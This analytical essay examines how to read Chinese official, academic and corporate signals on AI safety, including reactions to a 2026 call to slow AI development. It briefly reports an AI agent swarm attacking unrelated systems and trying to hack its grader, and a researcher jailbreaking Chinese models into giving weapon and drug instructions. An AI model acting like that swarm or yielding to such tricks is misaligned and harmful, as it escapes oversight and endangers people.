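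Newer official work doesn't change this much. In July 2026 the authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models, which covers data leaks and false answers among other subjects (Richard Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The Supreme People's Court has since issued an opinion on liability for AI. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, a provider of AI software is liable only if it was at fault, but the official commentary says that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. This could eventually give companies a reason to test for loss of control, because a company that had never done so might struggle to show that it had been careful. No binding Chinese rule is known to require such tests.

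### Shanghai and Beijing

There don't seem to be recent figures for Chinese institutions' spending, staffing or paper output on AI safety, so comparisons between laboratories have to rely on the work itself.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the most to support its leader's warnings. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, together with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The report on these tests, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), credits Concordia AI with the biological and chemical tests. The laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI safety institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked that the work's subjects and methods were close to those of British and American evaluations.

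The framework has "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning. In the version for open-weight models, developers consider what a model can do, who might misuse it and where people will use it. They then ask whether society could withstand the harm. For example, a model that can help design a virus is less dangerous where companies that make DNA check every order. This is sensible but leaves a lot to judgement, and a developer who wants to release a model can always take an optimistic view of society's defences.

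The "safety" label also covers some work that has little to do with frontier risk. Zhou Bowen, who heads the laboratory, has said that researchers should move from making AI safe to making safe AI, by considering safety from the start. His main example is the SafeWork research. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that its key model, SafeWork-R1, was trained much like other leading models. Other SafeWork projects deal with false answers, checking AI-written code and saving computing power. Simply counting the laboratory's safety papers would therefore overstate its work on catastrophic risk.

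The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) has produced far less safety work, although its chairman, Huang Tiejun, has warned about advanced AI for a decade. Huang has said that people should match their enthusiasm for building AI with equal effort to deal with its dangers, though he doubted that they would. In a 2025 interview, he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp.

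The obvious explanation is that Huang isn't very worried, but there are others. BAAI's main role is to develop the field in Beijing and bring people together, and the city has another institution for safety research, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) presents a set of tests for frontier risks, and most of its 21 authors, including Zeng Yi, belong to that institute. Perhaps officials were content to leave the subject to Zeng's institute. Chinese developers may also expect to benefit from foreign safety research without paying for it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says that Chinese AI companies see themselves as "fast followers" that can rely on American work on alignment, and BAAI might think the same way.

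BAAI's record therefore shows that safety is a low priority for the academy. It's weaker evidence of what Huang believes, since a worried chairman may not be able to change his institution's purpose. Zeng's record matches his public words better because his warnings about extinction have research behind them, though his institute also depends on people taking the subject seriously.

### Interviews and closed meetings

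Private conversations can reveal what documents leave out, such as who opposed a proposal or why an institution took so long to appear. Much of what is known about the rivalry to become China's AI safety institute comes from interviews. An interviewer can also ask follow-up questions, which is the simplest way to find out whether someone has thought about a danger or is only repeating a phrase they learned.

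But private meetings aren't necessarily candid. Chinese participants in unofficial dialogues have to keep to Beijing's positions, and Grünberg and Stec add that think tanks that actively support those positions increasingly dominate such meetings. The people foreigners most want to hear from may therefore be especially unlikely to attend.

Foreign organisers also choose which Chinese experts to invite. Suppose that 20 out of 100 Chinese AI experts are seriously worried about losing control of AI, and the organisers of a dialogue on that subject invite half of the worried experts and one in 20 of the others. Ten worried experts and four unworried ones would attend. Even if everyone were honest, the foreign participants would meet a group that was 71% worried, compared with 20% of all the experts.

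Politeness makes this worse, since a guest at a safety conference is unlikely to tell the hosts that he isn't interested in the subject. Foreigners who want another invitation also have a reason to describe the meeting favorably. Grünberg and Stec still think these meetings are worth having because they keep people talking when official relations are bad. That is a good reason to hold them, but it doesn't make what people say there better evidence of what they think.

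A private remark deserves more weight if it was awkward for the person who made it. For example, the Chinese scholars who complained in 2023 that official messages made them unpersuasive abroad gained nothing obvious by saying so. A remark also deserves more weight if somebody with different interests confirms it. Agreement among foreign specialists is less useful than it looks, because they often know the same people in Beijing. The American journalist Derek Thompson consulted a dozen experts on China and AI for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026). Their views are well informed, but they shouldn't be counted as a dozen independent sources inside China.

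### The Counter-Espionage Law

Since 2023 foreigners have found it harder to carry out any of these checks. A revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect that July. Grünberg and Stec describe it as one of several security and data laws that restrict foreign access to data and harshly punish the mishandling of "sensitive" material, which the laws define only loosely. Foreign think tanks that want to work in China also need approval from the Ministry of Public Security and a Chinese sponsor.

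A Chinese engineer may want to tell a foreign researcher how a new model did on a test of hacking skills. But the engineer can't be sure whether the result counts as sensitive, so the safest choice is to talk about something else. The researcher may then conclude that the company doesn't run such tests.

Written sources have also become harder to get. In spring 2023 CNKI, the largest Chinese academic database, suspended many foreign subscribers' access to some of its collections, including dissertations and conference papers, where young researchers often write at length about new subjects. If foreign researchers find fewer Chinese texts on AI risk than an earlier study did, they need to rule out reduced access as the cause.

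### What DeepSeek didn't say

DeepSeek is a useful test of what public silence means, because some information about the company came out before it published its policy. The *South China Morning Post* reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek was testing its models for frontier risks. Lee repeats the report and notes that the company didn't publish the results. The source may have wanted to improve DeepSeek's reputation, so the report alone was fairly weak evidence.

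The December policy describes tests in four areas of risk and explains why DeepSeek runs them without filters, so the company had probably been working on these risks for some time. Its earlier silence was therefore probably not a sign of indifference. DeepSeek may have kept quiet because its results were embarrassing, because officials might have considered them sensitive, or because it saw no advantage in publishing them. Liu's article opens by saying that DeepSeek has now also begun to pay attention to loss of control, so even a Chinese journalist seems to have dated the company's interest from its first publication on the subject.

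The other disclosure was a leaked transcript of a closed meeting in May 2026, where DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who rarely speaks in public, addressed investors. Thompson, relying on the *South China Morning Post*'s account of the transcript, says it showed that Liang was devoted to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some American experts had insisted that Chinese companies weren't seriously trying to build AGI, and the leak is evidence against that claim.

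Liang presumably didn't expect foreigners to read his remarks, so he wasn't trying to impress them. But he was talking to investors, and may well have exaggerated his ambitions to appeal to them. Chorzempa points out that DeepSeek openly says its goal is AGI, so the leak is useful mainly as evidence that Liang told investors much the same thing as the company tells the public. We can learn little from it about whether he worries that AGI could escape control.

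### What students think

Surveys can reach people who don't speak for an institution. In April 2024 two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. They recruited the students through online forums open only to current students and paid each 3 to 20 yuan.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral or unsure |
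|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% | 12% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| The world should pause work on large AI systems for at least six months | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| AI will eventually be more intelligent than people | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 17% | 64% | 19% |

The students also ranked possible causes of human extinction and put AI with the wrong goals last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. About 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

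The answer on regulation is the hardest to interpret. Chinese respondents tend to overstate their support for the government when asked directly, and the students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, so some may not have felt anonymous. It would help to know how many of them think the government should regulate almost anything, but the researchers knew of no survey on this.

Fear of the authorities doesn't seem to have shaped every answer. When asked which risk of AI concerned them most, the largest group of students, 27%, chose its use for surveillance. Published Chinese work on AI risk tends to avoid this subject when it involves the party-state. The students didn't have to say whose surveillance they meant, which probably made the answer safer to give.

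A random sample of 1,028 students would have a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points. But these students chose to answer an online survey about AI, so the real uncertainty is larger. The survey also predates the Politburo's study session on AI and DeepSeek's rise to fame, and students who now use far more capable models may have changed their minds.

The results can't show whether Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi means what he says about extinction, but they are evidence against the suspicion that senior scientists are only repeating what everyone around them already thinks. In 2024, most students at Tsinghua, where Yao is a professor, and at its main rival disagreed with his warning that AI might wipe out humanity. The scientists may have thought about the problem for longer, or they may have picked up their concern from foreign colleagues.

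## A worked case: Chinese responses to calls for an AI slowdown in 2026

In September 2026 the head of the American AI company Anthropic called for slower development of AI. Chinese officials and state newspapers reacted angrily, and some foreign readers concluded that China had rejected cooperation on AI safety. Within two weeks the Chinese and American governments had held talks on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

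American policy depends partly on how people read such reactions. Thompson often hears the argument that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Many of the people who tell him this add that they aren't experts on China.

### A quiet summer

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI models so that safety work can keep up. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said publicly that safety might require pacing. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026), Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment found some coverage in mainstream Chinese media, but no official Chinese statements and no major policy debate.

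Officials' silence is weak evidence of what they thought, because nobody had yet asked China to do anything. Yaqiu Wang argued in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) that the Chinese debate on AI was quiet because of "control, not consent". If so, the lack of public objections to fast development didn't mean people were happy with it.

Chinese media were clearly allowed to discuss the dangers behind the proposal. In July, Guancha had printed Zeng Yi's warning about human extinction. On 9 August, the site Sina Finance ran a column by Yu Huashen, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026), which explained existential risk to business readers. Yu repeated a forecast that automated researchers might make ten years of progress in one year, and wrote that early forms of self-improving AI had already appeared while safety measures lagged badly.

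The two governments were already discussing AI. Wang notes that Trump's visit to Beijing in May had produced an agreement to cooperate on "AI guardrails". In *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Fudan University research centre welcomed the visit as a step towards handling AI more pragmatically.

On 10 September the state news site Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report that three Anthropic researchers feared uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. In Cowhig's translation, the report includes the qualification that the researchers did not see an imminent threat. Although the *Global Times* is nationalist and Anthropic is American, the report does not mock the company or call the warning a plot.

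### An essay with two messages

Two days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, a process that could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

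He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

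Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

Amodei's essay also treats China as a danger. He writes that America can slow down only as far as its lead over authoritarian regimes allows, and names the Chinese Communist Party as the main one. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes the essay's warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling. He also wanted action against Chinese "distillation", the training of a model on a better model's answers.

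He wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He was probably trying to reassure Americans, but a Chinese reader who suspected him of wanting to keep China behind could quote those words as proof.

### What the spokesman said

Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded on Monday 14 September. He said that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI development, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only make it harder for the world to govern AI well. The fullest English version of his words is in a *Global Times* article, Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*.

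News reports differed on what Guo was rejecting. The News International presented his remarks as a reply to Amodei's call for chip restrictions, while Qi called them a response to the "slow down" narrative. A *Fortune* report, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), went furthest, saying that both Trump and Xi had rejected the idea of a slowdown and citing Guo's remark as the evidence for Xi.

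Guo's words don't support that conclusion. He didn't mention slowing down or say whether China would discuss it. "Confrontation and vicious competition" fits the chip restrictions better than the safety proposal. A government opposed to any safety cooperation might have said this, but so might one that wanted cooperation and disliked Amodei's description of China. His answer was official, but on the usual scale it ranks well below Xi's July speech, which called for measures against loss of control. It also carried little risk for the ministry, since few people in Beijing would object to criticising an American executive who had just attacked the party.

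On the same day, TC260, a standards committee under the party's internet regulator, published the third edition of its AI safety framework, which warned that AI was already showing signs of speeding up its own development. This was the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. The committee must have prepared its text earlier, so it wasn't replying to him. But its warning is evidence against reading "fear-mongering" to mean that Beijing considers the danger imaginary.

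Stan reports that the commerce ministry also attacked the essay, calling it "further proof" that America wants technological hegemony in AI. Sheehan and Zhuang mention only the Foreign Ministry and state media in their account of the official reaction, so it is less certain that the commerce ministry said this. Even if it did, the ministry handles trade disputes, so its objection would be better evidence of Chinese views on chips than on safety.

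### The editorials and their experts

The *Global Times* was much more explicit than Guo. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, it said the essay looked like a "voice of reason" but was really a "Cold War script" for AI. Later editorials in the *Global Times* and *China Daily* argued that Amodei wanted to hold Chinese companies back with export controls and then use the American lead to set global rules without China. They also accused American companies of using China as an excuse for reckless spending and for regulations that would shut out smaller American rivals.

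*China Daily* writes mainly for foreign readers, but the *Global Times* commentary circulated in Chinese on WeChat, so the anger was also aimed at Chinese readers. Commentary in either paper has less authority than a *People's Daily* editorial.

Sheehan and Zhuang think the focus on China was predictable. They write that if someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the party, the party will respond to the attack. The *Global Times* report of 10 September supports their view. In the same week, the newspaper calmly reported a warning from Anthropic researchers, then condemned one from the company's chief executive that came with demands for chip controls.

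The comparison isn't perfect, because the first article was a news report and the second a commentary. Amodei was also more prominent than his researchers, and his essay appeared less than two weeks before Xi was due in Washington. The Foreign Ministry was already annoyed with Anthropic that month over a separate report on alleged China-linked activities. So the attack on the party probably explains much, but not necessarily all, of the change in tone.

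The *Global Times* also quoted experts. Stan and Qi between them name six:

| Expert | Field or institution | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang Ligang | Telecoms and technology policy | Amodei wants China's cooperation while restricting its chips, computing power and models |
| Xiao Qian | Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua | Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models |
| Liu Shaoshan | Embodied AI (AI in robots), Shenzhen | Talk of AI deciding the fate of civilisation turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" |
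| Ma Jihua | Telecoms industry | Leaders who struggle to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down, and no company really will |
| Li Yong | China Association of International Trade | Talk of runaway AI is an excuse that protects investors |
| Zhou Mi | Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation | America assumes others will treat it as it would treat them; major economies need to coordinate |

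None of these commentators argues that China should refuse to discuss safety. Li comes closest to dismissing the danger, while Ma only predicts that a slowdown won't happen. Zhou's call for coordination is compatible with Amodei's third step, though Zhou would presumably want coordination without the export controls.

Four of the six work on telecoms or trade. They are reasonable people to ask about chip restrictions, but not about whether a swarm of AI agents could escape control. The paper chose both the experts and which of their remarks to print, so the table is better evidence of what the paper wanted from experts than of what Chinese experts think.

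Xiao Qian is the most useful example of the six because her earlier position is known. Before the May summit, she argued that China and the United States shouldn't neglect cooperation on AI safety. Her remark about Anthropic's commercial interests is compatible with that view, but someone who had read her only in the *Global Times* would probably think she opposed cooperation.

None of the six is known to have published a signed article in Chinese about Amodei's proposal. Such an article would be better evidence than a newspaper quotation, because the writer could choose to discuss pacing rather than answer a reporter's question about American motives. Without one, there is very little public evidence of what think-tank scholars thought of the proposed slowdown.

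### A programmer's blog post

According to Sheehan and Zhuang, China's business and technology press was calmer. Much of its coverage simply reported which American executives supported pacing and described the camps in the debate. Duff found Chinese articles about earlier Western essays on AI similarly neutral.

The reaction that spread most widely was a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. He published it on his personal WeChat blog on 13 September, after the company released its latest model. Irene Zhang translated parts of it for the newsletter ChinaTalk (*How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026).

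Liu thought AI could lead either to communism or to a world like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies control most resources and keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He began to describe how AI would raise living standards under communism, then stopped: "let's stop here; I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise".

Writers rarely point out where they have censored themselves. Liu may have been joking, and nobody can know what he would have written next. But he broke off at the subject of communism, not the dangers of AI. He evidently felt free to say that technology companies might leave most people with weak AI, and that AI would soon do his job as well as he could. This fits the wider pattern of Chinese authors finding politics riskier to write about than AI.

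He then wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI cheap and available to everyone. He said that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang finds the comparison abhorrent but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against China.

Liu risked little by attacking Anthropic, because he was praising his employer and criticising a foreign rival. The state-owned business news outlet Yicai covered his post sympathetically, and the post was still online five days later. His remarks about his own work are more revealing. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model's calculations run efficiently on chips, and he expected AI to match him within six months or a year. If he slacked off or sabotaged training, he wrote, other companies would carry on and destroy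 his career anyway, so he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race".

In this post, Liu explains only why it would be useless for him to slow down alone, much as American companies say they can't slow down without China. His argument doesn't rule out a slowdown that everyone joined, so the post shouldn't be counted as a Chinese rejection of one. He even sounds as if he might welcome it. But his fear is about his job and who will own AI, so the post is poor evidence that he worries about humans losing control of it.

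Zhang describes the comments on the post, and on the sites Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, as overwhelmingly supportive. Some commenters dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism. Moderators would probably have deleted comments that agreed with him about the Communist Party, so the support may have been less unanimous than it looks. But nobody had to call Anthropic "techno-fascist", so the anger seems real.

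### The same suspicion on both sides

Zhang writes that political analysts in Beijing use balance sheets and polls to explain what American companies and politicians do. They read much the same posts and papers as their American counterparts, but they look for evidence of a coordinated plot against China, a habit she traces to the Maoist decades. She doesn't fault their methods, but she thinks the analysts miss how sincerely many Americans hold their beliefs and how bitterly Americans disagree with one another.

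That summer in Seoul, she explained Amodei's thinking to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years. Amodei believes that democracy is better than authoritarianism and that AI may multiply a country's power, so he wants democracies to keep the lead in AI. The man was baffled and asked whether that was really all. This is only one conversation, but it shows how a belief familiar in Washington can look like a cover story elsewhere.

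Foreign readers treat Chinese warnings in much the same way. When a Beijing scientist talks about human extinction, these readers ask who funds his institute and whether his words help Chinese diplomacy.

The American critic Dave Karpf shares Chinese analysts' suspicion of Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower pace. Karpf wants limits on AI companies but doesn't want the companies to set them.

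Asking whether a position goes against the speaker's interests is also a useful test for American statements. Export controls mainly hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so Amodei's support for them is almost no evidence that he fears losing control of AI. Giving outside evaluators access to the company is better evidence, because they might find and report something embarrassing. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. None of the six experts addresses this commitment in the arguments listed in the table. An analyst in Beijing who looked only for commercial motives would miss it, which is the same mistake an American would make by looking only for propaganda and overlooking the safety tests by Zeng's institute.

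### Rejection or scepticism?

In November Sheehan and Zhuang argued that foreign readers had taken the official reaction for the whole Chinese response. They found that much of the technology and policy community was sceptical of pacing but hadn't rejected it. Some sceptics doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Both groups might still change their minds. Those who distrust Amodei might listen to the same proposal from another scientist, especially if it left out the chip controls. A reliable way to check that companies were complying might persuade those who think a slowdown is impractical.

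Their case is strongest on the public texts. Anyone can check that the official statements and editorials focus mostly on Amodei's treatment of China. It is much harder to test their most interesting claim, that in conversations some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as one possible response.

These people are unnamed because they could get into trouble, so outside readers can't tell how close they are to decision-makers or whether several of them work together. The sample also probably overrepresents people who are worried about AI risk, as the guest lists of foreign safety dialogues do.

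When the advisers spoke of "an interest in pacing", they may also have sincerely wanted it only for American companies. The leading American models are still somewhat ahead of China's, so China would catch up if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't. The remark would be much better evidence if the advisers had said which Chinese models should wait, and for how long.

The timing could make the conversations more convincing. After 14 September, a Chinese adviser who told an American that pacing deserved consideration was departing from the tone of the Foreign Ministry and the state press. That would have been a little awkward, which makes the remark better evidence than the same remark made before the essay, when there would have been almost nothing awkward about it.

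Sheehan and Zhuang caution that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing", and they are describing experts, not the leadership. Their article is good evidence that not everyone in China dismissed the idea, but weaker evidence that anyone with the power to slow Chinese companies is considering it.

### The Washington summit

On 16 September, two days after Guo's remarks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America was open to discussing shared AI risks with China at talks that weekend (Curi and Caputo, 2026, in *Scoop*). China went ahead with the meeting. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Officials there discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open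 AI incident reporting channel*.

China's commerce ministry later described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). AI safety had therefore entered official talks through trade negotiators, who might well be more interested in chips than in the risk of losing control of AI.

Xi was in Washington for a summit from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The White House then said that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. Beijing didn't comment immediately, according to *China, US to open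 AI 'comm channel'* (2026), but the next day Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed the channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November. Beijing's initial silence was therefore not a reliable sign of its position.

The governments described the outcome slightly differently. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), while Xinhua's announcement still called it "artificial intelligence". The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

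Neither country agreed to slow down. Trump was also against a slowdown, so the lack of an agreement doesn't show that China blocked one. On 14 September he had written that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. At the summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump didn't offer a slowdown, so Xi never had to accept or refuse an American offer.

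### What happened next

On 10 November Bessent said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists methods of testing advanced models among the expected topics. It isn't clear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting or became part of the summit.

On 16 November the party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than the party's. Still, it's hard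 to maintain that the party considers such warnings mere fear-mongering when its own journal has printed one.

Trump met Xi three days later and said afterwards that they would do "some joint guardrails". Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, so the American account of the guardrails needs confirmation from Beijing.

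Amodei hasn't changed his position on China much. In his November essay, he applauds the incident channel but still wants America not to loosen its export controls. Chinese critics therefore still have the same objection to his plan.

### What each reading would have predicted

The dispute over the Chinese response is easier to settle if we separate three possibilities. China might reject all cooperation on AI safety. It might cooperate on safety but refuse to slow down. Or its officials and experts might be sceptical of a slowdown but open to persuasion. Suppose that a reader considered these equally likely on 14 September. With invented chances that China would agree to an incident channel under each, the reader should have changed their estimates roughly as follows:

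| Reading | Chance of agreeing to a channel | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all safety cooperation | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Cooperates, but won't slow down | 70% | 33% | 44% |
| Sceptical, but open to persuasion | 75% | 33% | 47% |

The agreement is strong evidence against the first reading. The chance in that row is above zero because a government can easily announce a channel and then leave the other side's messages unanswered. The two countries had also been planning to cooperate on AI since May, so China may have been reluctant to withdraw whatever it thought of Amodei. Even if that chance were 30%, the first reading would end up with a probability of only about 17%.

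The summit hardly helps us choose between the other two explanations, because both predict that China would criticise Amodei, attend the talks and accept a channel that left its companies alone. The *Qiushi* article doesn't help either, since officials can take a danger seriously without agreeing that development should slow.

Chinese companies' conduct gives some support to the second reading. According to jacquesthibs, Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". These companies are pursuing the development that Amodei most wants to slow. But American companies, including Anthropic, are pursuing it too, so the Chinese companies' pursuit of it doesn't show that they would refuse a slowdown that applied to everyone.

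The third reading would gain support if Chinese negotiators discussed how to verify limits on training, or if scholars like Xiao Qian published detailed pacing proposals in Chinese. The second reading would look much more likely if China kept discussing incidents and tests but refused to put the speed of development on the agenda, even after the United States offered to slow down.

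## Where China watchers disagree

On 29 April 2026, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan spoke by video to a panel on AI that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted on Capitol Hill. Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Xue said that the many agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, put both remarks on a list of promising signs from China. Two American analysts, Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk, cited the same panel as part of a Chinese "offensive" on AI governance.

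China watchers agree on what Zeng and Xue said but disagree about what such remarks are for, what "safety" means in them, whether the speakers have any influence at home, and whether China's leaders expect very powerful AI at all.

### Do official statements show intent?

MIRI's list, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), has twelve entries, most of them official. The first is Xi's July 2026 speech on keeping AI under human control. The list also includes a 2023 speech to the Security Council by Zhang Jun, China's UN ambassador, who said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Another entry is Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's January 2025 warning to the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino",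 a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores.

The best reason to take the list seriously is that officials in different posts have said much the same thing for at least three years, under two American presidents. A government that has asked at the UN for a stop button would also find it awkward to oppose one later, as may have happened with the nuclear test ban.

But nearly every entry in MIRI's list comes from an event or publication with foreigners in the audience, and a government unworried about AI risk would have said most of it too, out of politeness. MIRI looked for promising signs, as its title indicates, so the list can't show how typical they are. Zeng appears in four of the twelve entries. The nuclear agreement is the most specific entry, but neither president is known to have wanted AI in charge of nuclear weapons anyway.

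Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, takes a position between MIRI and the sceptics. Lim thinks Beijing will deal with AI risks but wants an equal say in setting international standards.

It is hard to find a named analyst who argues outright that Beijing talks about safety to trick its rivals into slowing down. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, come closest, though they argue about the effects of China's engagement and don't claim to have proved deceit. They argue that countries are still working out the norms for AI, and that whoever sets them gives its own companies an advantage. China presents itself as a generous provider of AI governance, which appeals to developing countries. If its rules spread, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models, while American companies will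 face extra costs, friction and political dilemmas. Wong and Fedasiuk think this could happen even if China's engagement has been "more performative than substantive". Their argument doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity, so it is hard to refute by pointing to sincere Chinese scientists.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, draws some evidence about motive from an official expert commentary on the 2025 edition of China's AI safety framework. The commentary said the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and lay a foundation for Chinese AI to expand abroad. Colville concludes, "at the risk of sounding cynical", that an image that appeals to foreign safety researchers may serve state aims that conflict with safety.

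The commentary is good evidence that promoting exports was one purpose of the framework. It doesn't show that this was the only purpose, since a company that wants foreigners to trust its products has a reason to make those products trustworthy.

The claim that China wants to slow its rivals faced a test in September 2026. Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace would have served that goal, and Beijing could have endorsed the call and urged American companies to begin at once. Instead, it accused him of fear-mongering. His demand for chip controls explains some of the anger, but a government campaigning to slow American AI would probably still have praised the half of the essay that helped it. The episode is much weaker evidence against the view of Wong and Fedasiuk, who worry mainly about markets and standards.

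Self-interest and belief can also lead to the same policies for years. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that energy security explains China's solar panels and electric cars, since the country imports so much oil and gas, but not its effort to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, or its work on emissions from steel, aluminium and cement. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers really believe in climate change, and that AI safety will likewise need to become a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. Critics could reply that China still builds coal-fired power stations. Even so, Chan's method is a good one for AI, where analysts can look for safety measures that growth, exports and censorship don't already explain. There are a few, such as Z.AI's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, but they come more from companies than from the state.

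### Does "safety" mean the same thing?

Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". In a China Media Project article that summer, Colville named Clark, Sheehan and Singer as people who see Chinese and Western ideas of safety converging, and urged caution about that view.

Colville's main evidence is a set of standards for generative AI that the CAC released in March 2025 and that took effect in November. They list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers have to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that had promised in December 2024 to test their models for safety contributed to the standards, so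 he thinks the standards are a fair guide to what the companies meant by the promise.

He also tested the resulting models. When he asked in English for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, models from Z.AI and DeepSeek listed the government's achievements but named no programmes. Alibaba's model named some, along with government-sponsored ones. A few months later, it took him about five minutes to get DeepSeek and Alibaba models to give instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives, using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI closed his group's accounts after a single such attempt.

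The two tests make a stronger case together than either does alone, because they show that the models were well trained on the dangers the state checks for but badly defended against dangers that would alarm people anywhere. Still, one group ran both tests, on models from 2025, and people also find ways around the safeguards of Western models. Colville was too pessimistic in thinking that Xi's support for open-source AI made any retreat from it impossible. Z.AI and DeepSeek have since adopted policies that could delay or restrict the release of their strongest models' weights.

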